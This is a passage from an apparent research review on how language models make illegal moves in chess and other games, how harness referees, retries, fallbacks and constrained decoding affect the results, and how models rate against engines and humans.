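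An inability to follow the format is an unlikely explanation. In the 1,000-position test, o3 gave a legal move 98.0% of the time in the same mode and also without the list, so at most 2% of its replies could have been unreadable. Gemini 2.5 Pro, when given the list, has a similar gap between the test, where 99.4% of its moves were legal, and games, where 67.7% were.

The token limit can't be the whole explanation either. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dropped from 98.6% in the test to 74.1% in games in Bullet mode, where a proper reply is only a few tokens long. Retries could account for part of the gap, because a model that repeatedly fails in one position adds a failure each time. The 51.1% is a poor measure of o3's chess, because only about 3% of the moves that the harness could read were illegal.

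### What changes without the list

Several models played in ChessArena both with and without the legal moves in the prompt. The table gives Liu and colleagues' results as percentages of all attempts. The models are from 2025, and their opponents differed between the two conditions.

| Model and mode | Parsing failures, with list | Parsing failures, without | Illegal moves, with list | Illegal moves, without |
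|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, Blitz | 5.0 | 9.8 | 1.6 | 18.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3, Blitz | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.5 | 40.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Chess, Blitz | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 30.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Standard | 31.8 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 9.2 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, Standard | 2.1 | 16.9 | 0.3 | 8.7 |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, Blindfold | 1.0 | 2.8 | 1.3 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Blindfold | 0.1 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 24.7 |

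Illegal moves rise steeply in every row when the list is removed, while parsing failures usually change much less. The clearest case is Qwen3-8B-Chess, a version of Alibaba's small Qwen3-8B that Liu and colleagues trained on chess with rewards for correct format, legal moves and good moves. Without the list, it had no parsing failures, but almost a third of its attempts were illegal, so even after this training it still relied on the list to play legally.

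Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking, a reasoning model from ByteDance, is the exception. In Standard mode, its rate of parsing failures rose by almost 15 percentage points and its rate of illegal moves by about 8. It may have reasoned for longer because it had to work out the legal moves itself, and so run out of tokens more often. If so, some of its parsing failures were caused by difficulty with the position.

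Replies with no readable move make illegal moves look rarer than they are, because they can't be counted as illegal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's illegal-move rate is 9.2% across all replies, but 15% across those the harness could read.

*ChessBench* (2026), an analysis of a chess leaderboard that names Anthropic's Claude as its author, reports a much larger effect from giving the model a list of legal moves. It puts Claude Opus's legal-move rate at 8% without the list and 73% with it. These figures are secondhand, and the analysis gives neither the model's version nor the prompt. It treats the jump as proof that the model's weakness is working out which moves are legal. That may be part of the explanation, but a model that only had to copy a move from a list should get close to 100%, as most models in ChessArena's 1,000-position test did. The remaining 27% suggests a problem with format or instructions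 as well, which could also explain some of the failures without the list.

### Stronger models and later moves

Game Arena is a harder test of whether models can make legal moves because its chess prompt does not list them, and the harness gives no reason when it rejects a move and prompts for a retry. Google DeepMind counted these retries for models available in February 2026. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3 Flash Preview needed fewer than 0.2 per game against every opponent, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. Grok 4, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning and o3 occasionally needed between about 0.5 and 1.7. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five, and often more than ten.

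These counts combine illegal moves with badly formatted ones, so they can't show which kind the weaker models produced. But in games with many retries, only about 10–20% of the retries came in the first half of the game. A model that had trouble with the format would presumably make formatting errors from the first move, so most of these errors probably had to do with the position.

Google DeepMind suggests that the models had memorised standard openings and struggled as positions grew more complex. The pattern was similar in the second benchmark, which has more varied openings, but this is weak evidence against memorisation. Those openings are only one move long for each side, and all of them probably appear many times in the models' training data.

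Models also needed more retries against stronger opponents, probably in part because stronger opponents give check more often. Check makes most normally reasonable moves illegal, which would explain why ignored checks were so common in Game Arena. A weak model may therefore make more illegal moves late in a game partly because it is losing, even if it understands the board as well as it did earlier.

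For models from later in 2026, *ChessBench* lists a "coherence" score, which multiplies the share of legal moves by the share of games completed without an illegal move. In July 2026 the scores were 0.915 for GPT-5.4, 0.890 for GPT-5.5, 0.810 for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and 0.764 for Claude Fable 5. Neither factor can exceed one, so GPT-5.4 completed at least 91.5% of its games without an illegal move, and Claude Fable 5 at least 76.4%.

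The score for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is in line with Game Arena's result for its predecessor. An average of fewer than 0.2 retries per game means at least 80% of games had none. So by 2026, illegal moves were uncommon for the best models but still occurred.

Playing legal moves and playing well are also different skills. The rankings in *ChessBench* don't fit well with its argument that weak results follow from illegal moves. GPT-5.4 has the highest coherence but only the fourth-highest rating (1029), while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is third in coherence and first in rating (1149).

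### Reading a position and working out its moves

A model may make an illegal move because it misread the board, or because it read the board correctly but misjudged which moves were legal. Liu and colleagues tested both abilities in one task. They gave each model a FEN and the name of a square, and asked which piece stood there and which legal moves it had. Some of the 200 questions named a square that was empty or held a piece of the side not to move, so the correct list of moves was empty.

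DeepSeek-V3 identified the contents of the square 97.0% of the time but found only 75.3% of the legal moves, and 18.2% of the moves it listed were wrong. GPT-4.1 did better. It identified the piece 98.0% of the time and found 92.1% of the legal moves, and 10.7% of the moves it listed were wrong. Both models made far fewer errors in reading the board than in working out the moves. Qwen3-8B, before its chess training, had trouble with both and identified the piece only 36.0% of the time. The reasoning models o3 and DeepSeek-R1 scored above 98% on every measure.

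*Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk, 2026) tested two related abilities separately across 35 games. The models received the complete rules in Game Description Language, a logical notation that describes a position as a set of facts, such as the contents of each square. In one task, the model received a position and a move for each player, and had to list every fact that was true afterwards. In another, it had to list every legal action in a position. A program that interprets the rules exactly provided the correct answers.

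Each answer received two scores. The strict score counts only answers that are completely correct. The other score is the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts that appear in both the model's answer and the correct one, divided by the number that appear in either. If the correct answer has 50 facts and the model leaves one out, the index is 0.98 but the strict score is zero.

Predicting the next position was the easiest task. Gemini 2.5 Pro got it completely right in 95.6% of cases on average, Gemini 2.5 Flash in 83.6%, the open-weight model GPT-OSS 120B in 80.6% and Llama 3.3 70B in 31.3%. In chess, both Gemini models got the position completely right in 85% of cases, GPT-OSS 120B in 80% and Llama 3.3 70B in 15%. Llama's average Jaccard index in chess was still 0.973, so its typical answer was nearly right, with a few wrong or missing facts.

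Listing the legal actions was noticeably harder. The stronger models still had fairly high Jaccard scores, but their strict scores fell, which means their lists were often mostly right with a few mistakes. Świechowski and colleagues report that common errors in their tests included made-up rules, superfluous facts and faulty syntax.

The difference between the tasks makes sense in chess, because applying a move changes a few squares and perhaps the castling rights, while listing the legal moves requires a model to consider every piece, look for obstacles in its path, and check whether each move would leave the king under attack. The common error in Game Arena is to omit this last check, which requires looking at the opponent's possible replies.

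The results of Świechowski and colleagues don't translate directly into rates of invalid moves. A player needs only one legal move, not the full list, so leaving out a legal move does no harm unless it was the best one. Including an illegal move is more dangerous because the model may choose it. The researchers' prompts also included the full rules, which most chess harnesses leave out.

### Keeping track over many moves

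Errors in predicting the next position matter more when a model has to follow a whole game from its moves, because they add up. Świechowski and colleagues found that accuracy fell as they asked models to simulate more steps. If a model updated a chess position correctly 85% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have the right position after ten moves only about 20% of the time.

In ChessArena's Blindfold mode, the model sees the moves but no board. Without the list of legal moves, Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking made illegal moves in 39.2% of its attempts in that mode, compared with 8.7% when it had the board position in FEN notation. Liu and colleagues also found that reasoning models' illegal moves tended to come in longer conversations than their legal ones. Conversation length made little difference for non-reasoning models, which fits the earlier observation that some of them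 were mostly guessing from the last move.

Forgetting can't explain the late illegal moves in Game Arena in the same way, because the prompt includes the current position on every turn. The model more likely struggles to work out what the rules allow in an unfamiliar position, and the growing list of moves in the prompt may make this harder.

### Games with other kinds of rules

Errors in chess are easy to classify because every move has a short name and a software library can check it. *MINDGAMES* (2026) describes a competition at the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference that used four games that are less uniform. In Colonel Blotto, two players secretly divide their troops among several battlefields. In a three-player version of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the players talk and then each choose to cooperate or defect. Codenames is a team game of one-word clues, and Secret Mafia is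 a six-player game of hidden roles, similar to Werewolf.

Seventy-six teams submitted 944 agents, and the organisers identified weak rule-following as a major bottleneck. Some teams had trained their models further or given them code to run, so the results don't measure prompting alone. One of the two divisions admitted only open-weight models with fewer than nine billion parameters, and many models of that size couldn't finish a game in LLM CHESS.

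Errors affected the results of some games more than others. *MINDGAMES* reports that they had fairly little effect on the rankings for Colonel Blotto and the prisoner's dilemma, while the rankings for Codenames reflected both strategy and the ability to follow the rules. In Secret Mafia, a few agents made so many errors that they skewed the overall results.

The form of the actions probably explains some of this. A decision in the prisoner's dilemma has two options, but a Codenames clue must be a single word with a number, and Secret Mafia requires different actions by night and by day. Games with more players are also more likely to include an error. If each player has a 5% chance of making a serious error during a game, at least one will do so in about 10% of two-player games and 26% of six-player games. An agent could therefore climb the Secret Mafia rankings by making fewer errors than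 its opponents, even if it was no better at detecting lies.

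## What should the referee do with an unusable move?

The referee is the part of the harness that enforces the rules and handles invalid moves. Researchers have programmed it to respond to these moves in very different ways, and the choice can change the same model's score and sometimes its rank.

### The rules in use

In Game Arena's chess matches, a model forfeits the game if its first attempt and three retries all fail. Google DeepMind withholds the reason for each rejection so that the model has to find its mistake by reasoning about the position.

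In poker, the same platform allows one retry. After a second illegal action, the harness checks on the model's behalf if there is no bet to call, and otherwise folds. The match continues, but the model can lose a lot of chips by folding. Suppose it has put 50 big blinds into a pot and would have broken even on the hand. If it is forced to fold, it loses all 50. One such hand in a hundred lowers its result by 50 BB/100, two-thirds of what it would lose by folding every hand.

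In Werewolf, a player that uses up its retries forfeits its turn, which the rules always allow. Chess does not let a player pass, so a chess referee can only end the game, ask again or choose a move itself.

Losing a turn is a mild penalty in a puzzle with no opponent. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAST*, trained a model on Minesweeper, Sokoban (pushing boxes onto targets) and Rush Hour (sliding cars out of the way). According to the paper's appendix, an illegal action leaves the puzzle unchanged, uses up one turn and returns a short correction. The main text contradicts this by listing an illegal move among the events that end an attempt. Under the appendix's rule, if a tenth of all attempted moves are invalid, a 40-move solution takes about 44 turns on average, so the model fails only if the turn limit is tight.

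In *Legal Is Not Good*, Lucca (2026) used a harsher version of the lost turn for hexfolk, a strategy game in which a player can take several actions per turn. An unreadable or illegal action, or a reply that takes longer than 60 seconds, ends the turn. The model gets no retry and loses any actions it had left that turn.

A referee can also play a fixed action and discard the game. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had four small open-weight models play ten-round games, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player answers A or B. The parser accepts a single letter, and otherwise takes the first capital A or B that stands alone, so a reply such as "A better choice is B" would count as A. If the parser finds neither, the harness plays B, scores the round and ends the game, which the main analysis excludes.

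Recording an unreadable reply as B can bias the results, because B betrays the other player in the prisoner's dilemma. The study also measured how often models switched between letters, so an unreadable reply would make a model that had otherwise always played A appear to switch. Lorè and colleagues avoided these problems by excluding the affected games, which was feasible because there were only 39 out of 19,200. When they repeated the analysis with the fallback actions included, none of their 96 comparisons gained or lost statistical significance.

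Excluding games with errors works less well when errors are common. Even in this study, errors were spread unevenly across models. Falcon 3 7B accounted for 25 of the 39 games with errors, and Qwen 2.5 7B for none. In chess, weak models make most of their errors late in the game and often when in check, so excluding these games would remove many that the model was losing and make it look stronger than it is.

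In *Safe Equilibrium Policy Optimization for Strategic Agent Policies*, Arumugam, Manku and Dhanda (2026) tried to recover the action the model was about to choose. They trained two models of about four billion parameters on Kuhn poker, auctions and similar games, and could not parse the reply in 3–9% of rounds. When this happens, the harness keeps the model's reasoning and adds a request for the final action. It then runs the model once over the whole text to score every possible next token, and plays the valid action whose first token scores highest.

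Picking the valid action that the model scores highest takes one extra pass through the model and always gives a usable move. It works best if the reasoning has already settled on a move, since the harness then only has to read it off. If the model is undecided, picking the top score removes the randomness that poker requires. A policy that should bluff with the jack one time in three would never bluff in a recovered round, though at a failure rate of 9% its overall bluffing rate would fall only from 33% to about 30%. The method also needs actions that start with different tokens. In chess, it could not decide between Nc6 and Nd7 if both began with the token "N".

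### What retries can fix

Let *p* be the probability that an attempt is invalid, *k* the number of retries and *n* the number of moves the model has to make. If attempts are independent, all the attempts at one move fail with probability *p*^(*k*+1), and the model gets through the game without a forfeit with probability

(1 − p^(k+1))^n.

For a game in which the model makes 40 moves, this gives:

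| Invalid attempts | No retry | One retry | Two retries | Three retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 44.6% | 98.4% | 99.97% | over 99.99% |
| 10% | 1.5% | 66.9% | 96.1% | 99.6% |
| 30% | under 0.01% | 2.3% | 33.5% | 72.2% |
| 50% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.5% | 7.6% |

A model that made errors in 10% of its attempts but otherwise played perfect chess would lose nearly every game under a rule with no retries and almost none under Game Arena's rule. To finish 99% of its games, a model could make an error in at most one in 4,000 attempts if the rule allowed no retries, or one in eight if it allowed three.

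These figures are too optimistic if errors cluster in certain positions. Suppose a model still gets 10% of its first attempts wrong, but all the errors come from five difficult positions per game, where each attempt has an 80% chance of failing. The first attempt and all three retries then fail in 41% of these positions, and the model gets through all five in only 7% of games, compared with 99.6% under the formula. Retries help when the model has made a slip, but much less when it fails to detect a check, especially if the harness doesn't mention the check.

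Clustering by game has the opposite effect when there are no retries. If a model fails on 20% of attempts in half of its games and never in the other half, its average failure rate is again 10%, but it finishes about 50% of its games instead of 1.5%.

The late errors in Game Arena suggest that chess errors cluster by position. A harness can test this by logging how often retries fail. If errors were independent, a retry would fail as often as a first attempt.

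At a temperature of zero, the software always picks the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same invalid reply. A retry is useful only if the prompt changes or the sampling is random. Game Arena meets both conditions, since it adds a note to the prompt that the move was not legal and uses each provider's default settings.

### What a fallback action does to the policy

Let π be the model's policy restricted to valid moves, with the probabilities rescaled to add up to one. If the model could retry without limit, and each retry drew from the same distribution, the harness would play exactly π, just as if it had applied a mask over whole moves.

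If the harness instead plays a random legal move after an invalid one, the policy becomes

(1 − p)·π + p·u,

where *u* gives every legal move the same probability. Take the earlier position after 3. Bb5+, and the model that plays the illegal Nf6 40% of the time, c6 40%, Bd7 10%, and Nc6 and Nd7 5% each. The harness spreads the 40% for Nf6 evenly over the six legal moves, about 6.7 points each:

c6 46.7%, Bd7 16.7%, Nc6 11.7%, Nd7 11.7%, Qd7 6.7%, Ke7 6.7%.

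The model never chose Qd7, which lets White take the queen with the bishop, but this policy plays it once in 15 games that reach the position. If attempts are again assumed to be independent, *k* retries before the fallback change *p* to *p*^(*k*+1), so three retries would reduce the random share from 40% to 2.6%.

Any other fallback works the same way, with *u* replaced by a policy that always folds, always passes or always plays B. The more invalid moves a model makes, the more it plays like its fallback. This usually hurts a strong model, but a weak one may benefit if the fallback plays better than it does, and hexfolk provides an example of such a model.

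### How constrained decoding works

The referee never has to handle an unusable move if the model can only produce legal ones. Constrained decoding ensures this by blocking, at each step, every token that could not continue an allowed answer. The software sets the blocked tokens' scores to minus infinity, which makes their probabilities zero, and scales up the other probabilities so that they add to one.

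Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write down what this does to a whole answer. Let Z₁ be the share of probability that the model gives to allowed tokens at the first step, Z₂ the share at the second step, and so on. An allowed answer's new probability is

P(answer) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T).

The formula explains why constrained decoding, in the earlier chess example, left c6 at 40% but raised Nc6 from 5% to 25%. For c6, the model gives no probability to forbidden tokens at any step, so every Z is 1. For Nc6, the first token "N" is allowed, but the model then gives 80% to the forbidden "f6", so Z₂ is 0.2, and 5% divided by 0.2 is 25%.

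Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, call this token-by-token masking myopic because it doesn't account for where the remaining tokens lead. A mask over whole moves avoids this problem by rescaling the probabilities of complete answers, but doing that exactly is impractical for long texts.

Nguyen and colleagues also use the formula to prove that constrained decoding cannot lower the correct answer's probability if the constraint allows that answer and the prompt and the reasoning before the answer stay the same. This is because the formula divides the probability by the Z values, each of which is at most 1.

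This proof assumes that the model gets one attempt and that an invalid answer counts as wrong. If c6 is the best move in the example, constrained decoding does no harm, because it leaves the chance of playing c6 at 40%. But unlimited retries would raise that chance to 67%. Retries can therefore preserve the relative probabilities a model gives to valid moves better than token-by-token constraints can, provided the model doesn't keep repeating the same error.

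### Do strict formats harm reasoning?

The proof assumes the reasoning stays the same, but a strict format can change how a model reasons or stop it from reasoning. In *Let Me Speak Freely?*, Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024) reported large drops in accuracy under strict formats. On school mathematics problems, Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5% in plain text and 23.4% when it had to fill in a given JSON template. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from 76.0% to 49.3%, while Gemini 1.5 Flash stayed at about 89%.

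Some of these losses have simple causes. On a task that required joining the last letters of several names, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode always put the answer before the reason, so the reasoning came too late to help. Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies to the mathematics problems failed to parse 60% of the time, which may explain part of its drop. But Tam and colleagues argue that parsing errors were not the main cause overall. On the last-letter task, they found a gap of 38 points for Llama 3 8B, even though only about 0.15% of its JSON replies failed to parse.

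The same study found that JSON mode matched or outperformed free text on several classification tasks. One task asked for a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, which resembles choosing from a list of legal moves. Tam and colleagues suggest that restricting the possible answers helped by preventing selection errors.

Lee and colleagues measured the effect of requesting a format separately from the effect of enforcing it with a decoder, which the 2024 comparison had mixed. They gave six open-weight models the same mathematics, science and logic prompts with and without constrained decoding. Asking for a format lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a statistically significant effect, 36 already showed one without constrained decoding. Most of the loss in accuracy seems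 to come from having to reason and produce a structure at once.

Three recent closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, scored no lower on average when asked for a format. Enforcing the format in the decoder can still lower scores on a particular service. On competition mathematics, GPT-5.4 nano lost 2.7 points when asked for XML, a markup format, and 59.4 points when the service also enforced it.

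Nguyen and colleagues repeated the comparison with matching prompts and formats on eleven open-weight models of up to 32 billion parameters, and constrained decoding generally helped. They distinguish between enforcing a format, such as JSON, and ruling out answers that cannot be right. In the last-letter task with four names, for example, the answer must have exactly four letters. Enforcing both the format and the length, with the reasoning unchanged, raised Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy from 60.7% to 66.1%. Ruling out impossible answers, as restricting a player to legal moves does, gave more consistent gains than enforcing a format, with improvements of up to 17.4%.

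Requiring the reasoning itself to follow a pattern was less reliable. Making models begin with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's score by 6.6 points on problems from a 2026 competition.

Neither of the 2026 studies tested games, but both support letting the model reason freely and constraining only its final answer. In the version Nguyen and colleagues favour, the model switches from free to constrained output within one reply, which adds fewer than 15 tokens. On this evidence, a legal-move constraint is unlikely to make a model play worse if it can reason first.

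### The hexfolk experiment

Lucca wrote hexfolk in November 2026, so the models could not have seen its rules or positions in training. Two players compete on an island of 11 × 11 hexagons. Each starts with a capital, one warrior and five stars. Cities produce stars, and players spend them on units, technologies, roads, walls and growth. A player wins by capturing the enemy capital or by having the higher score after 30 rounds. Both players see the whole board, and combat involves no chance.

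The main models were Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3B, which are small and need little compute. Each played in two versions. The free-text version received the rules and the state and wrote an action as JSON. The constrained version also received a numbered list of the legal actions, and constrained decoding limited its reply to one of those numbers. The two versions therefore differ in both the information they receive and the replies they can give.

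Lucca used a pre-registered protocol, recording the questions and expected answers before playing the games that would test them. It reserved a set of game seeds, the numbers that determine the map and the dice, for the final tests. Each pair of players played the same maps from both seats, with 50 games for each pairing that involved a hosted model. Lucca called one player better only if the 95% confidence intervals of the two win rates did not overlap. It amended the protocol several times as new players joined, and most amendments were written before the games they covered.

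Five simple programs served as reference players. The first moves at random. The second follows a short list of priorities, such as capturing a city if possible and keeping units at home to guard it. The third tries every legal action and picks the one that leads to the best immediate position. The fourth is the game's built-in AI. The fifth is a search program that plays promising actions five turns ahead and takes about 60 milliseconds per decision.

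When the small models answered in free text, 98% of their decisions in the main test were invalid (2,966 of 3,026 for Llama and 2,983 of 3,032 for Ministral). Lucca had expected 10–50%. Each invalid action ended the turn, so these players did almost nothing and won no games against either the random player or the priority list.

The constraint removed every invalid action, but the models still played badly:

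| Player | Wins against random | Wins against priority list | Wins against one-step lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search, 60 ms | 100% | 95% | 89% |
| Built-in AI | 98% | 65% | 71.5% |
| Priority list | 98% | – | 69% |
| Nimble (decision model) | 100% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini (decision model) | 80% | 0% | 22% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, constrained | 10% | 0% | – |
| Ministral 3B, constrained | 2% | 0% | – |
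| Both models, free text | 0% | 0% | – |

Lucca had predicted that the constrained versions of the models, which choose from a list of legal actions, would beat a player that picks from the list at random. The prediction was clearly wrong. Llama won five games against the random player, drew eight and lost 37, while Ministral won one, drew two and lost 47.

#### Why they lost to random play

The game logs suggest that one reason is how early the small models ended their turns. A turn continues until the player chooses the action that ends it, and because the game rewards expansion, even aimless actions before then are better than none. Besides ending the turn, the random player averaged 2.8 actions per turn, Llama about 0.9 across its games, and Ministral 0.4. Llama typically ended a turn with 20 stars unspent and Ministral with 32, compared with six for the random player.

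Short turns can't be the whole explanation. Lucca also ran Qwen 2.5 7B on a local computer, and it took 2.7 actions per turn against the random player, almost as many as its opponent. It won 15 games, drew 15 and lost 20, which was much better than Llama but not measurably better than chance.

Another possible reason was the order of the list. The action that ends the turn always came last, and the models strongly preferred certain positions. When Llama ran locally against the random player, it picked the first option in 66% of its decisions, compared with the 27% expected from a uniform choice. Lucca therefore had the two local models play another 50 games each against the random player, with the list shuffled before every decision, and predicted that they would end their turns less often. Instead, the share of turn-ending actions barely changed from their earlier games against it for Llama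 (38% to 40%) and rose for Qwen (27% to 47%).

Llama's wins rose from two to nine out of 50, and Qwen's fell from 15 to 11. Lucca doesn't count either change as a real difference because the confidence intervals overlap. That test is strict, so the order may still have contributed to Llama's poor result, since Llama was no longer measurably worse than the random player with the shuffled list. But neither model beat random play in any order.

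The constrained reply contains only a number, so the model cannot write out any reasoning before it chooses. The research on formats suggests that this could matter a good deal. Lucca's experiments do not rule it out as a further explanation, because they do not include a version that reasons first.

#### Decision models and search

The two decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of text, were also guaranteed to give legal actions but played much better. Google's Gemini model beat the random player in 40 of 50 games and lost all 50 to the priority list. Nimble, from Bespoke Labs, beat the random player every time and won 20, drew three and lost 27 of its games against the priority list. It took about five actions per turn and usually had only one star left at the end. Since neither model gave an illegal action, the difference between them must come from how well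 they chose.

The search program beat every other reference player in at least 89% of games. It did not play the decision models or the hosted language models, but it won all 12 games against each of the two constrained local models. Like AlphaZero's search, it can try out actions on an exact copy of the game.

Frontier models were too expensive to test, so the results can't be extended to the strongest models of late 2026. They do show that legal play can still be worse than random play, and how much rankings can depend on the referee's fallback rule. If the referee had replaced unusable moves with random legal ones, about 98% of the free-text versions' moves would have been random, and they would have played almost like the random player. The random player easily beat the constrained versions, so this change alone would probably have reversed the ranking of the free-text and constrained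 versions.

### Formatting or play?

A common objection to game benchmarks is that they measure formatting instead of play. A model may find the best move and still lose because it wrote the move outside the required tags. The effect can be large. DeepSeek-R1 roughly doubled its score against a random player when another model wrote out its final action.

The usual reply, that following the rules is part of playing, is convincing for the rules of the game but much less so for the rules of the harness. A player who leaves the king in check has made a chess mistake, and a referee who quietly replaces the move hides that mistake. But chess does not require a move to appear after the words "Final Answer", and a person would not lose the game for writing "knight to d7" instead of "Nd7".

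Most of the invalid actions Lucca examined in Llama's free-text games broke the game's own rules. About 75% were attempts to train a unit in an occupied city, which the prompt said was not allowed. For Ministral, the share was 43%. Neither model became competitive when all formatting problems were removed, so formatting does not explain their results.

A referee can recover a badly written move, for example with the method of Arumugam and colleagues, and still penalise an illegal one. Replies that run out of tokens are harder to classify because either kind of error can cause them. Publishing the number of each kind of error, counted before any retry or fallback, lets readers judge for themselves.

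The right rule also depends on the purpose of the comparison. A strict referee that provides no list of legal moves can test whether a model knows the rules of chess. But a trained policy with a mask doesn't need to know them, because the mask removes illegal moves. To compare how well the two choose among legal moves, the prompted player should also be told which moves are legal and have room to reason before it answers.

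## How well do they play chess and other games where everything is visible?

In September 2023 OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a model that continues a text instead of replying in a conversation. If a user typed the opening moves of a game in PGN (Portable Game Notation, the usual format for chess records), the model would add a sensible next move, and it could often play a whole game this way. Liu and colleagues credit the discovery to Nicholas Carlini, who wrote about it that year. The chat models of the time played far worse.

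The difference still shows on *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, a leaderboard that covers models released up to November 2026. Each model receives the position in FEN notation, a drawn board and the moves so far, but no list of legal moves. A model that makes an illegal move gets one retry, and forfeits the game if that fails too. Ratings are calibrated against opponents with fixed ratings, including a random player at 400 and Maia-1100, a network trained to imitate amateur players, at 1628. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct is rated 1643 after 118 games, which is decent amateur play. GPT-4 is rated 6, and the chat model GPT-3.5 Turbo is rated −500 after 299 games, with only 47.8% of its first attempts at a move being legal.

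People offered several explanations. One was the format, because continuing a game record is common in web text and answering a request for a move is not. Another was that training a model to be a chat assistant damages the skill. A third was that OpenAI had put more chess into this model's training data.

Later results count against the second explanation as a general rule. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists another chess leaderboard, which rates "continuation" and "reasoning" play separately. In April 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had the highest continuation rating, 1810, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest reasoning rating, 1874. Both are chat models, so chat training doesn't necessarily destroy the ability to continue a game.

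Format alone doesn't seem to be enough either. ChessArena's Blindfold mode presents the moves as a conversation, which is fairly close to a game record. When given the legal moves, GPT-4.1 had almost the same rating in that mode (1699) as with a FEN (1686), and DeepSeek-V3 did worse (1437 against 1553). Outsiders can't easily test the third explanation because OpenAI hasn't published the training data.

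### Games against a random player

LLM CHESS tested each model in 30 games against a random player, a much weaker opponent than a club player. Kolasani and colleagues found that reasoning models won 45.4% of the time on average and the others 0.7%. Like the study's error rates, these averages appear to include models that lost every game through invalid replies. Without those models, the averages would be about 54% and 1.5%, so reasoning models would still be far ahead.

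At its medium reasoning setting, OpenAI's o3 won all 30 games, averaging about 20 moves each. At the low setting, it won 27 and drew three. Non-reasoning models that avoided invalid replies mostly drew. Qwen2.5-Max, for example, drew 29 games and lost one, and its games averaged almost 100 moves a side, the limit. Like GPT-4o, these models could make legal moves but couldn't deliver checkmate.

The quality of individual moves shows the same divide. GPT-4.1 Mini blundered on 31.3% of its moves, compared with 4.2% for o4-mini at medium reasoning. GPT-4.1 Mini found Stockfish's first choice on 4.1% of its moves, compared with 19.5% for o4-mini.

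### Games against engines

The Dragon engine's weakest level is rated 250, and each further level adds 125 points. In the matches against it, o3 at its low setting earned the highest rating, 758. The other models that Kolasani and colleagues tested, versions of o3-mini, o4-mini and Grok 3 Mini, were all rated below the average chess.com member.

o3's overall rating of 758 is lower than two of its individual results imply. It scored 71.9% against level 5, rated 750, and 3.0% against level 10, rated 1375. Kolasani and colleagues add 35 points to each model's rating because it always plays Black. With that correction, the first result implies a rating of about 950 and the second about 800. The overall rating can be lower than both only if o3 did worse against the four weakest levels than a 758-rated player should. Timeouts, which count as losses in these matches, are one possible reason. In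 any case, 758 probably understates how well o3 played when its games went normally.

Liu and colleagues used Maia-1100 as their human benchmark and put it at roughly the level of an average player, about 1600 on Lichess. None of the 13 models they tested, all from 2025 or earlier, beat it. In ChessArena's own ratings, Maia-1100 was rated 2220, o3 1948, ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1830 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 1819. By the Elo formula, o3 should score about 17% against Maia-1100. The random player was rated 1524, and seven of the 24 language model entries were rated lower, partly because of forfeits.

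Forfeits don't affect the 1,000-position test. Besides the share of top-three moves, Liu and colleagues computed a move advantage:

advantage = average of (Q(chosen move) − Q̄) / Q̄,

where Q is Stockfish's estimate of the chance of winning after a move, and Q̄ is the average of Q over all legal moves in the position. If the average move leaves a 40% chance and the model's move leaves 60%, the advantage is +50%. An illegal move has a Q of zero, which makes the advantage −100%.

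They also gave the models 1,008 puzzles from Lichess. A puzzle counts as solved only if the player finds every move of the solution. In the first two columns below, only the random player had a list of legal moves, which it needs in order to play.

| Player | Top-three moves | Move advantage | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maia-1100 | 78.3% | +107.6% | 74.6% |
| o3 | 62.0% | +80.2% | 55.6% |
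| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.5% | +36.5% | 14.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (Blitz) | 29.3% | +6.2% | 7.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Blitz) | 18.2% | −17.7% | 7.2% |
| Random player | 14.8% | −1.1% | 0.7% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's negative figure is due to illegal moves. With the legal moves in the prompt, its advantage was +25.6%. The gap between o3 and the other models is wider on puzzles than on single moves, as expected when every move has to be right. A player that finds each move 80% of the time solves about half of three-move puzzles, while one that finds each move 50% of the time solves one in eight.

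Epoch AI (2025), a research group, has a similar test in which each position has a single best move according to Stockfish. No frontier model scored as high as 40% when the group published the test on December 10, 2025. These positions may differ a lot in difficulty from the Lichess puzzles, on which o3 scored 55.6%, so the two results don't contradict each other.

### Games between language models

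Chessdom reported that o3 won the first Game Arena chess exhibition, in August 2025, against a field that included Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4. By the following February, o3 no longer ranked first. Google DeepMind ran a round robin with models available that month, and each pair played 40 games, 20 with each colour. It fitted Elo-style ratings to all the results and set the lowest model's rating to zero.

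| Model | Standard start | 95% interval | Varied openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 1325 | 1217–1428 | 1253 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 1297 | 1205–1405 | 1263 |
| o3 | 1009 | 928–1107 | 934 |
| GPT-5.2 | 933 | 849–1018 | 889 |
| Grok 4 | 773 | 701–868 | 739 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning | 632 | 556–725 | 635 |
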